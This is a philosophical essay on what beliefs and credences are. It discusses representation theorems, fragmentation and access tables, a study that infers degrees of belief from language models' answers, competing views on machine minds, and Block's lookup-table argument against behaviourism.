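Egan proposes a *minimalist* reading of everyday psychology, in which beliefs are inner states that can be true or false and that help to cause behaviour and other mental states. Everyday psychology describes what these states do by rules of thumb, such as that someone who wants something and believes there is only one way to get it will usually act in that way. It doesn't specify how the brain realises them. In support, she points out that children can ascribe beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, although they know nothing about cognitive architecture. Adults also tend to agree about who believes what, though they have very different ideas, or none, about what a belief is made of.

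Minimalism is still less superficial than Schwitzgebel's view. Egan imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martian scientists control its movements and speech remotely. Everyday psychology would predict its behaviour well, but she denies that it has beliefs, because its own inner states don't cause what it does. A dispositionalist could agree and say that the dispositions belong to the Martians, just as a puppet has no disposition of its own to wave. Schwitzgebel could add that the robot lacks the right experiences. But if the robot itself had all the right dispositions and experiences, Schwitzgebel would have to count it as a believer, while Egan would still deny that it has beliefs.

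Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument is conditional, and we can't infer how human memory works from a network with 21 units. If memory does work like that network, Egan and Schwitzgebel would have little to revise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would have much more to revise, because they explain card sorting and unconscious inference by the sentence-like structure of particular representations. They would need to show that a network can have that structure without storing the sentences separately, or find another explanation of those results.

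## Bets and word puzzles: how much psychology does the theory of rational belief need?

Cynthia's belief about the beer was all or nothing, but people also hold opinions with more or less confidence, as when someone thinks it will probably rain tomorrow. Philosophers represent such a degree of confidence as a number from 0 to 1 and call it a *credence*. Much of the theory of rational belief concerns how credences should fit together, how new evidence should change them, and how people should act on them. Bayesians, the theorists who work with these numbers, disagree about what the numbers describe in a person.

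One traditional answer is that we can infer credences from choices. Suppose Rosa can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. We raise the price until she no longer cares whether she buys it, which happens at 60 cents. If her credence in rain is c, the ticket is worth c × $1 to her, so c is 0.6. This calculation relies on expected utility theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, according to this theory a person should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, as she judges it. To find an option's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by her credence in it, then add the results.

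### One choice, two credences

On another day, Rosa can have a ticket that pays $1 if it rains or a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, and she doesn't mind which. It seems to follow that her credence in rain is 1/2. But let r be the value to her of an extra dollar on a wet day, and d its value on a dry day. All we can infer from her indifference is that

c × r = (1 − c) × d

If r and d are equal, then c = 1 − c, so c is 1/2. Now suppose Rosa sells umbrellas. She has plenty of money on wet days, so an extra dollar matters half as much to her then, and r = d/2. The equation becomes c/2 = 1 − c, so c is 2/3. She thinks rain is twice as likely as a dry day, but a dollar is worth half as much to her if it rains, so the two differences cancel out.

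Offering her more bets on the weather won't help. In the table below, the units of value are arbitrary, and two dollars are always worth twice as much as one.

| | Rosa values money equally | Rosa values it half as much in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of $1 if it rains | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value of $1 if it is dry | 1 | 3/2 |
| Ticket that pays $1 if it rains | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 |
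| Ticket that pays $1 if it is dry | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2 |
| 50 cents whatever the weather | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |

The value of every such bet depends only on the products c × r and (1 − c) × d, which are the same in both columns. A bet that wins $3 in rain and loses $2 otherwise is also worth 1/2 in each. We could give Rosa a credence of 0.9 and adjust the values to keep both products the same.

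A theorist can rule out the second column by assuming that a dollar is worth the same in any weather. That is sensible for most people when the prizes are small. But it is an assumption about Rosa's psychology, and her choices between the tickets don't support it.

We could instead ask her whether she is more confident of rain or of a dry day, or watch how surprised she is in the morning. *Measurement of subjective probability* distinguishes two approaches. One explains the numbers by how beliefs and desires together produce choices, and the other starts with relations between belief states. Being more confident of one thing than of another is such a relation, and it would separate the two columns. But anyone who relies on it has already accepted that credence involves more than choices.

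### A summary or a state in the head

Bayesians who want to base credences on choices usually appeal to *representation theorems*. These show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can represent her as having credences that obey the laws of probability and as always preferring the option with the greatest expected value. A typical condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

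Zynda points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected utility framework. For example, we can take the Rosa who has credence 1/2 in each kind of weather and replace each credence with its square, 1/4. Her degrees of belief in rain and in a dry day now add up to 1/2 instead of 1. If she then multiplies the value of each outcome by the *square root* of her degree of belief, she will make the same choices as before.

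Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, develops an account of when two such descriptions are equivalent, and concludes that some descriptions that fit the same preferences are not psychologically equivalent. The two columns for Rosa seem to describe different people, rather than the same person in different notation, since a dry day should surprise only one of them.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can't show what credences are or that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems don't guarantee that the probabilities we construct from someone's preferences are her actual degrees of belief.

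A theorist can avoid this gap by saying that a credence is only a number that summarises choices, which makes it an intervening variable in the 1948 sense, like Hull's habit strength. Asking whether Rosa's credence is really 1/2 or 2/3 then makes no more sense than asking which grouping of the terms in Hull's equation is the true one. But on this view Rosa's credence can't explain her indifference, because the credence only restates that indifference. The view is also hard to reconcile with a case that Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described in 2007, in which a Zen monk looks at a mountain and is confident that it is Everest, but has no preferences and so favours no bet.

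If a credence is a state in Rosa's head, there may be a fact about which column is right, and that fact may help explain what she does. But then we need evidence besides her bets to tell which column is right, just as we need evidence besides response times to choose between models of mental imagery that predict the same response times.

### Do people carry credences around?

Psychologists have some evidence on this question but haven't settled it. Weisberg (2020), in *Belief In Psyontology*, concludes from a survey of cognitive psychology that people have both graded and all-or-nothing beliefs, and that neither kind is more fundamental. If he is right, some states in the head come in degrees, but Bayesians can't treat every ordinary belief as a high credence.

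Norby (2015), in *Uncertainty without all the doubt*, doubts that graded beliefs are stable enough to do what Bayesians want. His target, which he calls the *storage hypothesis*, is that people have lasting credences that guide their decisions in many situations, or at least act as if they did. Because of the second option, his argument also threatens the view that credences only summarise choices. No single set of numbers will summarise a person's choices if those choices vary with how we describe the options.

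Norby's first example is Lot, who has a lottery ticket. When asked, Lot says that he will very probably lose. But when he thinks about how he will get to work next year, he takes it for granted that he can't afford a new car, as if he were certain to lose. He has had no new evidence and done no new reasoning in between. Norby argues that we don't explain this change by saying that Lot has an all-or-nothing belief that he will lose and a graded belief that only sometimes affects his thinking. Saying this gives the pattern a name but doesn't explain why Lot's uncertainty affects his thinking on some occasions and not on others.

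Norby and Jonathan Phillips tested whether people ignore small chances. Participants learned about two made-up categories of object, such as cartoon robots, and that an object with a certain feature had a 90% chance of belonging to the first. They then saw ten new objects with the feature, one after another, and could win a small prize by correctly saying whether all ten belonged to the first category. The chance that all ten did was 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the better answer was no. A significant majority said yes. When participants had to think of all ten objects together, they were more likely to say that at least one came from the second category. Norby describes this work as preliminary.

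A larger body of research concerns *unpacking*, which means replacing a description with a list of the possibilities it covers. Suppose we ask some people how likely Colleen is to go to college, and others how likely she is to go to one of two named colleges or to some other college. The second group will tend to give a higher estimate, although the questions are equivalent. If we ask about each possibility separately, the estimates will add up to even more. Listing unusual possibilities can instead lower the estimate. People may think someone less likely to buy "a strawberry slicer, an oyster knife or some other utensil" than to buy "a kitchen utensil".

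These studies mostly compare different groups, so a defender of stored credences could say that each person has a stable credence and that the wording biases her report of it. This is harder to say about an experiment by Joseph Redden and Shane Frederick. They described two gambles on a fair die, one that paid $50 for an even number and one that paid $50 for a 1, a 4 or a 6. People found the first gamble more attractive and rated themselves more likely to win it. Yet when they estimated the probabilities, most gave 50% for both. Even these people had tended to rate the first gamble as more likely to win.

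Norby suggests that instead of credences, people store possibilities, such as winning the lottery, with no numbers attached. When someone has to make a decision, an automatic process brings a few of these possibilities to mind, and she divides her confidence among them. If winning doesn't come to mind, she puts all her confidence in losing. The details may be wrong, and Norby admits that people's estimates may be much steadier under some conditions, such as when they think in frequencies. But his theory doesn't involve less hidden psychology than the Bayesian's. It replaces a set of numbers with a store of possibilities and a process that selects from it.

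### A word that won't come to mind

Is there an English word that ends in "mt"? Someone stuck on this question may know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. If a friend told her that "dreamt" ends in "mt", she could truthfully say she already knew that. So why couldn't she answer?

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, answer that she had the information all along, but it was not accessible for this purpose. Their other example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. Asked where Beatrice Ogden lives, he immediately says "23-H", but asked who lives in 23-H, he is stumped. We can't predict both responses if we can only say whether Jack believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden.

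They therefore describe a person's state of mind by an *access table*. Each row has a circumstance in which she might have to act, together with the information available to her in that circumstance. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they replace the information in each row with a set of credences that obey the laws of probability. Here is a small table for the puzzle, with invented numbers:

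| Circumstance | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" |
|---|---|
| Writing to a friend about a dream | 0.99 |
| Hearing the question "Does 'dreamt' end in 'mt'?" | 0.99 |
| Hearing the question "Does any word end in 'mt'?" | 0.05 |

Under Elga and Rayo's rule, a person should maximise expected value using the credences in the row for her present circumstance. Suppose a friend offers her an even $1 bet that some English word ends in "mt", and she is certain that no word except "dreamt" does. In the third row, the bet is worth 0.05 × $1 − 0.95 × $1 = −$0.90, so she should refuse. If the friend then mentions "dreamt", the second row applies and the bet is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1 = $0.98, so she should accept. Elga and Rayo can count both choices as rational, although no single set of credences supports both. If a table has only one row, their rule is the same as the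 ordinary one.

Elga and Rayo hold that what a person believes depends on the whole table, so the low number in the third row doesn't mean that she lacks confidence that "dreamt" ends in "mt". In their view, we should say that she believes something if the table predicts enough of the dispositions that go with believing it. As an example of such dispositions, they quote Schwitzgebel's list for the belief that there is beer in the fridge.

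### Watson's two bets

Elga and Rayo want such tables mainly because ordinary Bayesian theory demands the impossible of people who must solve logical problems. In one of their examples, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, and Watson learns that the answer is on a note nearby. Obviously he may look at the note. But on the usual theory, his credence in every logical truth, including the solution, is already 1, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

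A single set of credences that respects every obvious logical connection also respects some that are far from obvious. The step from "it is sunny and windy" to "it is sunny" is obvious, and anyone who understands "and" should be at least as confident in the second claim as in the first. But a long proof may consist entirely of obvious steps. If a person's credence never falls from one step to the next, it can't be lower at the end than at the beginning, even when the connection between the two is hard to see.

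Elga and Rayo avoid this result by spreading the steps over many rows. In each row, a competent person respects the connections among the sentences she is attending to, but she need not attend to every sentence at once. They model thinking as a series of moves between rows. Each move makes a little more logical information available, which she then keeps in every row.

In their second story, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence means that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both. Suppose Watson starts with a credence of 0.2 that the sentence is true. Accepting at once is worth 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15. If he expects thinking to settle whether the sentence is true, he can think first and accept only if it is, which is worth 0.2 × £95 = £19. So he should think first if the effort costs him less than £4. After working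 through the parts of the sentence, he gives it a credence of 0 and refuses the bet.

This calculation doesn't describe how Watson stores or retrieves sentences, and the omission is deliberate. Elga and Rayo say that the rows need not match parts of the mind, and that creatures with very different internal workings could share the same row. They borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. Likewise, an access table doesn't specify whether the woman with the puzzle had "dreamt ends in mt" in memory or worked it out from the spelling.

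### What is a fragment?

Philosophers often say that someone with a table like this has a *fragmented* mind, and call the information in each row a fragment. Norby objected to such talk in *Against fragmentation* (2014). He adapts the example of David Lewis's three inconsistent beliefs about a street and a railway. In Norby's version, a man believes that one street runs north–south, that another runs east–west, and that the two are parallel. The first two beliefs guide him on some occasions and the third on others.

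He first asks whether fragments might be real divisions in memory, and finds that they would have to cut across every division psychologists have found. People seem to store facts about animals separately from facts about tools. But a picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses and not of what she knows about spiders, although both are in the same store. Whether a memory comes to mind also depends on how recently and how often she has used it, and on cues. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may be able to when she sees the letters "Sal".

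Suppose, then, that fragments are only a way to model behaviour. The theory might include the law that if you believe something, you will act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing it is active. Norby can find no meaning for "active" here except that the fragment is guiding what you do. In that case, the law amounts only to the claim that you will act as if something were true when you are disposed to do so. A psychologist could find out when each belief guides behaviour and write those conditions into the law, but then the conditions would explain the behaviour and we could drop the fragments.

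A weaker law, that believers act on their beliefs in *some* circumstances, also fits states that aren't beliefs. Suppose you say, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." I know the tooth isn't gold, but I go along with what you said to keep the conversation moving, and for a few minutes I act as if the tooth were gold.

Andy Egan (2021), in his comments on Elga and Rayo's paper, raises a similar worry, although he has defended fragmented credences. Whatever a person is disposed to do, some way of pairing circumstances with information will fit it. If the values can also change from row to row, as Elga and Rayo allow, many ways will fit. Rosa's problem then arises in every row. The woman with the puzzle may refuse the first bet because her credence is low, or because she cares less about a dollar while she is busy with word games.

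Elga and Rayo accept that a table with a separate row for every occasion would be a useless list, so they ask for rows fine enough to capture most of what a person is rationally disposed to do, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. This partly answers Norby, because predictions based on a coarse row can fail. If Jack's first row covers every case in which he has a name and needs an apartment number, he should be able to redirect a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden as easily as he answers the question.

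Coarse rows can also be more informative than everyday descriptions. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks out thin, bearded men from police line-ups but helps an artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both are confused about whether the criminal had a beard, and we can tell them apart only by mentioning the circumstances. But neither Jack's table nor a witness's table explains why the rows divide where they do.

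### Is there a right level of description?

In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz (2026) agrees with Elga and Rayo that in many of these cases the person has the relevant information but fails to access it. He describes making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Someone could have explained the danger to him step by step, using only things he already knew.

Some theorists represent such mistakes by giving the player a positive credence in an impossible situation in which his move is safe. Schwarz finds no plausible account of what that situation would be like. The player wasn't wrong, for example, about whether the opponent's bishop could move or whether its move would be a threat.

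Schwarz thinks fragments are more promising but still too crude. A typical player can put two or three facts together and act on the result, but can't do this with seven or eight, and the models he knows of don't account for the difference. Bjerring and Tang (2023) make a related point in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. If one fragment contains all the premises and rules needed for a proof, it also contains the conclusion, however long the proof is. They argue that this is a problem for Elga and Rayo's decision theory too.

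Schwarz thinks we need a model of how people store information in various formats and retrieve it in the format a task requires. Retrieval may fail because converting the information is too hard or because the relevant part of memory is poorly indexed. Ideally, the model would leave out the details of anyone's cognitive architecture, so that it could serve as a general theory of belief and choice. But Schwarz isn't sure such a model exists. The pattern of successes and failures may come from lower-level facts about human memory that have no simple description at the level Bayesians care about.

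Elga and Rayo's comparison with phone books shows what such a model could add. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse phone books", which had the same entries as ordinary ones but were sorted by number, so a hacker could quickly find out whose number he had. We could draw up an access table for each book by trying different kinds of question and noting which were quick to answer. But anyone who knows how a book is sorted can work out its table in advance, including the rows for questions nobody has tried, such as who lives in a particular street. Similarly, if people find words mainly by how they begin, the letters "dre" should help with "dreamt" far more than "mt" does, and most other words should show the same pattern. An access table for "dreamt" alone gives us no reason to expect anything about other words. If Schwarz's doubts are justified, though, human memory may have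 nothing as simple as a sorting order.

So access tables depend on hidden states without naming them. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that some cognitive architecture is responsible for what a person can access, and that questions about it are important but outside their project. They also rely on it when they argue against the rival view that Jack has no belief about 23-H until he hears his neighbour's name. They ask what it is about Jack beforehand that lets him answer so quickly. They are right that something must, but we can't learn what it is from a table that records when he can answer.

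The same goes for a patient they describe who can't turn a card to match the angle of a slot but turns it correctly when she tries to post it through. The table needs one row for matching and another for posting. David Milner and Mel Goodale, who studied her, went further and proposed that the brain has two visual systems.

The table may be enough for judging a decision. We can say Watson was right to look at the note even if we don't know how his memory works. But we also criticise people for what they failed to think of. Andy Egan imagines that he is working on his comments when he has promised to collect his children from school. His choice has the greatest expected value given only the information he is using, yet he ought to have remembered the children. The rule for choosing within a row can't identify this mistake. To decide how much to blame him, we would want to know how easily he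 could have remembered, and that depends on how his memory stores and retrieves information, which the table leaves out.

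## Language models from outside: explaining what they do by ascribed beliefs and aims

Filling in an access table for a person would take a long time, because she remembers the earlier questions and her answers to them affect the later ones. A language model is easier to test, because researchers can put the same case to it in many separate runs, with nothing carried over between them, and see whether the answers fit together. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models to find out whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, would let an observer predict the rest. They interpret the number as the model's degree of belief.

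### Sixteen questions about one patient

In one of the study's three settings, the models read a profile of a patient, with twelve facts such as age, smoking and salt intake, and answered 16 questions about chronic kidney disease. Three questions asked how likely the patient was to have it. One of these asked for a number between 0 and 1, another offered five ranges of probability, and the third used a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A fourth question simply asked whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were decisions with a stated rule or stated stakes, in three wordings at four levels. At one level, the wordings were:

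- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Failing to screen a patient who has the disease costs nine times as much as screening one who doesn't.
- A bet gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

If the probability is 10%, the bet is worth 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 points. An agent that maximises expected value should therefore accept the bet above 10% and decline it below. The other two wordings have the same threshold, so the agent's answers to all three should agree.

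The second setting was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The models read the transcript of a game and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third setting, the models predicted which of two versions of a social-science survey experiment would produce the higher average response. Each setting had 500 cases.

Smolin and Wilder supposed that a model has a degree of belief z about each case, and that each yes-or-no answer depends on it as follows:

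log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each question has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose α is 2.2 and β is 2 for the question about screening. The model then recommends screening about 10% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.25, and 90% of the time when z is 0.5. Its threshold is therefore 0.25. A larger β would make the change from "no" to "yes" more sudden.

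The researchers estimated these quantities from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by *concordance* and *R²*. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

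| Test | Most capable models | Less capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the held-out answers | Concordance 0.8 to 0.95; R² 60 to 90% | Much lower |
| Predicting decisions in a new wording, a new setting or both | R² roughly 60 to 80% | Much less accurate than in familiar conditions |
| Using only the probability the model reports | Keeps over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models | Keeps less |
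| Thresholds across the three wordings | Close to the instructions | Vary with the wording |

The second row is the most impressive. The researchers fitted the formula to two of the three wordings, or two of the three settings, and predicted decisions in the third. A sceptic who used a separate rule for each question would have had no rule for an unseen wording.

Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision worded another way. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is irrational, since a risk-averse agent might do the same. The less capable models included Gemma 3 4B, a small model with four billion parameters, and the strongest included GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder contrast "early" models with highly capable ones, but the contrast is partly between small models and large ones. They are also not quite consistent about the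 weaker group. They suggest at one point that even these models can be usefully described as having degrees of belief, though not in the form of probabilities, but later doubt that early models can be described this way.

The figures exclude any case in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in a readable form, which removed over a third of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Every question concerned something that was either true or false, and each called for a single decision. A model might pass all these tests and still lose track of its opinions during a task that took several days.

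### Sixteen routes or one

The inferred number greatly reduces the links we need to describe, as thirst did in Miller's example. We would need 192 links to connect each of the 12 facts about a patient directly to each of the 16 answers, but only 28 to connect them through a single degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers for each case, which hardly improved the predictions.

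It doesn't follow that the model contains one state that produces all 16 answers. In Sober's test for chimpanzees, the experimenter holds the circumstances fixed and looks for any remaining correlation, but in the main analysis here the circumstances differ from patient to patient. If the model had 16 separate routes from profile to answer, each sensitive to age and blood pressure in much the same way, the answers would still rise and fall together across patients. A single number would then predict them well, even though nothing inside the model corresponded to it.

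Another experiment in the study comes closer to Sober's design. The researchers took 30 cases in each setting and had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then started five new runs from each piece and asked for a probability in each run. Within a case, about half of the variation in the reported probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed the same reasoning also predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

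In this experiment the case stays the same, yet there is still a shared cause. But that cause is a paragraph of text that anyone can read, so a behaviourist could count it among the observed circumstances. The result also makes it harder to say what has the belief. If a model's opinion about a patient depends on how its reasoning happens to go, some beliefs belong to a particular run rather than to the model itself. How much this matters depends on how far the probabilities moved.

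Rosa's problem comes up here too. The decisions can't fix the scale of the degrees of belief, because the formula would predict exactly the same decisions if we doubled the log-odds of every z and halved every β. Smolin and Wilder set this scale by assuming that the probabilities a model reports average out at z, so they rely on the model's reports as well as its decisions.

They say they are not trying to settle whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their number is therefore close to an intervening variable in the 1948 sense. It does more than restate the answers used to calculate it, because it also predicts answers to questions nobody has yet asked the model, which was Hempel's reason for keeping theoretical terms. But it predicts only what the model will write.

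### Belief with an asterisk

On some accounts, a summary of this kind is enough to ascribe a belief. Schwitzgebel sets out conditions for "belief*", the state a machine has if it behaves like a believer, whether or not it has experiences. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it says so consistently when asked, relies on it when writing about related matters, rarely contradicts it or claims not to know, and doesn't change its answer without new evidence. It should also draw the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing.

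In March 2025, he found that the models of the time met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the fact about Paris, but not in general. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded that the answer was cobalt. It didn't believe* either answer. Those models are now old, but the example still shows what would count as failing the conditions. The kidney study tests a different kind of consistency, since a model could report 30% for a patient and bet accordingly, and still be quite unreliable about the periodic table.

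Schwitzgebel thinks the practical need for such language will be greater with robots. If someone secretly moves a patient's pills, a nursing robot that goes to the old drawer will seem to think they are still there, especially if it then asks whether anybody has moved them. He expects people will soon stop bothering with the asterisk. But his own account of belief includes experiences, so a machine without any would be at best an in-between case of belief.

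Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to this requirement in *AI Wellbeing*. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. They seem right about how we would talk, but this may only show that we would ascribe belief* to the aliens first and leave the rest for later.

Interpretationists can apply the words "belief" and "desire" to language models without a qualifying asterisk. Smolin and Wilder quote a version of the view by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The most capable models in the study do well by this standard, but the definition doesn't specify how good the predictions must be. The study also tests only the part about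 beliefs, because the prompts gave the models their aims, such as points or fewer missed cases. The results are therefore little evidence of what a model wants when nobody has specified its aims.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give an example with a clearer aim. In a simulated village called Smallville, language models controlled the characters, and programs kept a written record of what each character observed. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they wanted to do, and worked their suggestions into the plan. These conversations would look unconnected if we ignored the goal.

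If being interpretable were enough, a thermometer might count as believing that the room is warm. Some interpretationists therefore add a condition. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett requires that ascribing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. We can explain a thermometer well by the expansion of mercury, but nobody can yet explain the party by listing the multiplications that produced it.

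The theory of meaning gives another reason to ascribe attitudes to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the view that a model's text has meaning only because it inherits it from what people have written, much as a photocopy does. But a model can draw a picture with typed characters and invent a name for part of it. Nobody has used the name for that part before, so its meaning can't be copied. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that Lederman and Mahowald answer this problem with interpretationism, on which the model intends to refer to that part of the picture if the best explanation of its behaviour ascribes that intention to it.

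### Machines, actors and minimal agents

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026) compares three views about ascribing beliefs and aims to language models. On the *mindless machines* view, these ascriptions are false and we shouldn't make them. A common argument for this view is that a language model only predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that we can describe any complex system at several levels. Just as a full account of someone's nerve cells wouldn't make it false that she feels cold, an account of a model's arithmetic doesn't by itself rule out beliefs.

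He does think the details of a mechanism matter for some mental words. When people with aphantasia solve rotation problems, we say they manage without images, not that they have images of an unusual kind. He calls concepts like this *deep*, because they apply only to states that work in a certain way, and suggests that belief and desire are relatively *shallow*. Similarly, "swim" is deeper than "fly", since we say that an aeroplane flies although it doesn't flap its wings, but we don't say that a submarine swims.

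On the *mere roleplay* view, we may use mental words for a language model as we do for a character in a play, without taking them literally. This is a sensible attitude to some of what the models write. For example, when a version of Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine business in the company's offices, it offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so we should expect them to produce such descriptions whether or not they have feelings.

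The comparison with acting creates a difficulty for the roleplay view. An actor playing an angry man really intends to seem angry, and that intention explains the performance. If a language model has no mental states, the view needs something else to explain why the model's character stays so consistent and takes account of new information. Training is one possible explanation, but Shevlin thinks it works better for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, than for current ones that search the web and cooperate with other systems.

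He therefore takes seriously a third view, on which language models are *minimal cognitive agents*, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He suggests asking several questions of degree, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how widely the model uses it in reasoning, instead of whether the model believes something. Schwitzgebel describes in-between belief in people similarly.

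### Beliefs that behaviour can't guarantee

Other accounts would deny that a language model has beliefs, however well it behaved. As Shevlin explains, Fodor held that believing something means being related to an inner representation built from parts, as a sentence is built from words. A system without such representations would have no beliefs, even if we could predict everything it did by ascribing beliefs to it. The philosopher John Searle held that belief requires consciousness. Shevlin also thinks language models are unlikely to meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's criteria for belief, such as discomfort at contrary evidence.

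Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. But they argue that language models meet important conditions set by several theories of representation. So a philosopher can set conditions on a system's internal states and still expect a machine to meet them.

Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Shevlin compares belief to vision. The cells that detect light in a vertebrate's eye work differently from those in an insect's, so a theory of vertebrate vision should mention the vertebrate kind, but a theory of vision in all animals shouldn't. Discomfort at contrary evidence may similarly belong in a theory of human belief. If we ask what human and machine beliefs have in common, we can't assume that everything found in human belief is essential, or that the two have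 anything interesting in common.

### The machine that looks up its replies

An older objection to behaviour-only accounts needs no theory of representation. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Passing this test would be a poor definition of intelligence, because judges can be gullible. A 1960s program of about two hundred lines picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock phrases, and its inventor's secretary wanted to talk to it in private.

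Block therefore gives the behaviourist a better account, on which to be intelligent in conversation is to be disposed to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type, including things no judge happens to think of. He even grants that we can define "sensible" without mentioning minds. Standard objections to behaviourism don't refute the claim that this disposition is enough for intelligence. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something could pretend to be intelligent, perfectly and in every situation, without being intelligent.

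Block's counterexample is a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up its replies. In his thought experiment, a large team of clever people has gone through every way a one-hour conversation could go and written a sensible reply for each point. The machine stores these replies in a table, and when the judge types something, it finds the entry for the conversation so far and prints the reply.

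To estimate the size of the table for a shorter conversation, suppose that each of the judge's remarks is ten words long and that she has on average only ten reasonable choices for each word. She can then make 10¹⁰ different first remarks, and the table must contain a reply to each. Every further remark multiplies the number of replies required by 10¹⁰.

| The judge's remarks so far | Replies needed at this point |
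|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 10⁵⁰ |
| 8 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

The replies in the first row would fit on an ordinary hard drive, since ten billion replies of 60 characters take up 600 gigabytes. The fourth row has about as many replies as there are atoms in the observable universe. The judge reaches the last row after typing a hundred words, which takes two and a half minutes at 40 words a minute.

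The argument is as follows:

1. The machine is disposed to reply sensibly to anything the judge might type.
2. So on the behaviour-only account, it is intelligent.
3. But all it does is find and print replies that other people thought of.
4. Something that does only this is not intelligent.
5. So the behaviour-only account is false, and whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

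Block calls the conclusion *psychologism*. It holds only that some ways of producing sensible replies don't count as intelligent, so a thinking creature needn't work as we do. Block imagines Martians whose minds are organised quite differently from ours, perhaps because they reason in some inner code where we reason in something like English, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

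Block's lookup machine can refute a claim about what intelligence is even if nobody could build it, because an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. People who define mental states by the surface pattern can't easily reject imaginary cases, because they use such cases themselves. Schwitzgebel illustrates superficialism with a creature made of solid balsa wood that acts just like a person, and he says it need only be conceivable, not physically possible. A philosopher who accepts the balsa creature as a test of her definition should accept the lookup machine as well.

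The table's physical impossibility does matter to what we can infer from behaviour. Since no table could hold all the replies, anything, including a language model, that converses sensibly for several minutes on topics it couldn't have anticipated must be doing something other than looking them up. The parameters of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is less than the table needs for the first remark alone. Millière and Buckner add that language models memorise some passages but have a limited capacity to do so, and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A subtler sceptic can say that the models succeed mainly on problems similar to ones they have seen, and fail after trivial changes to wording or structure. The table's size doesn't help us assess that claim, which is about what the models do instead of looking up replies.

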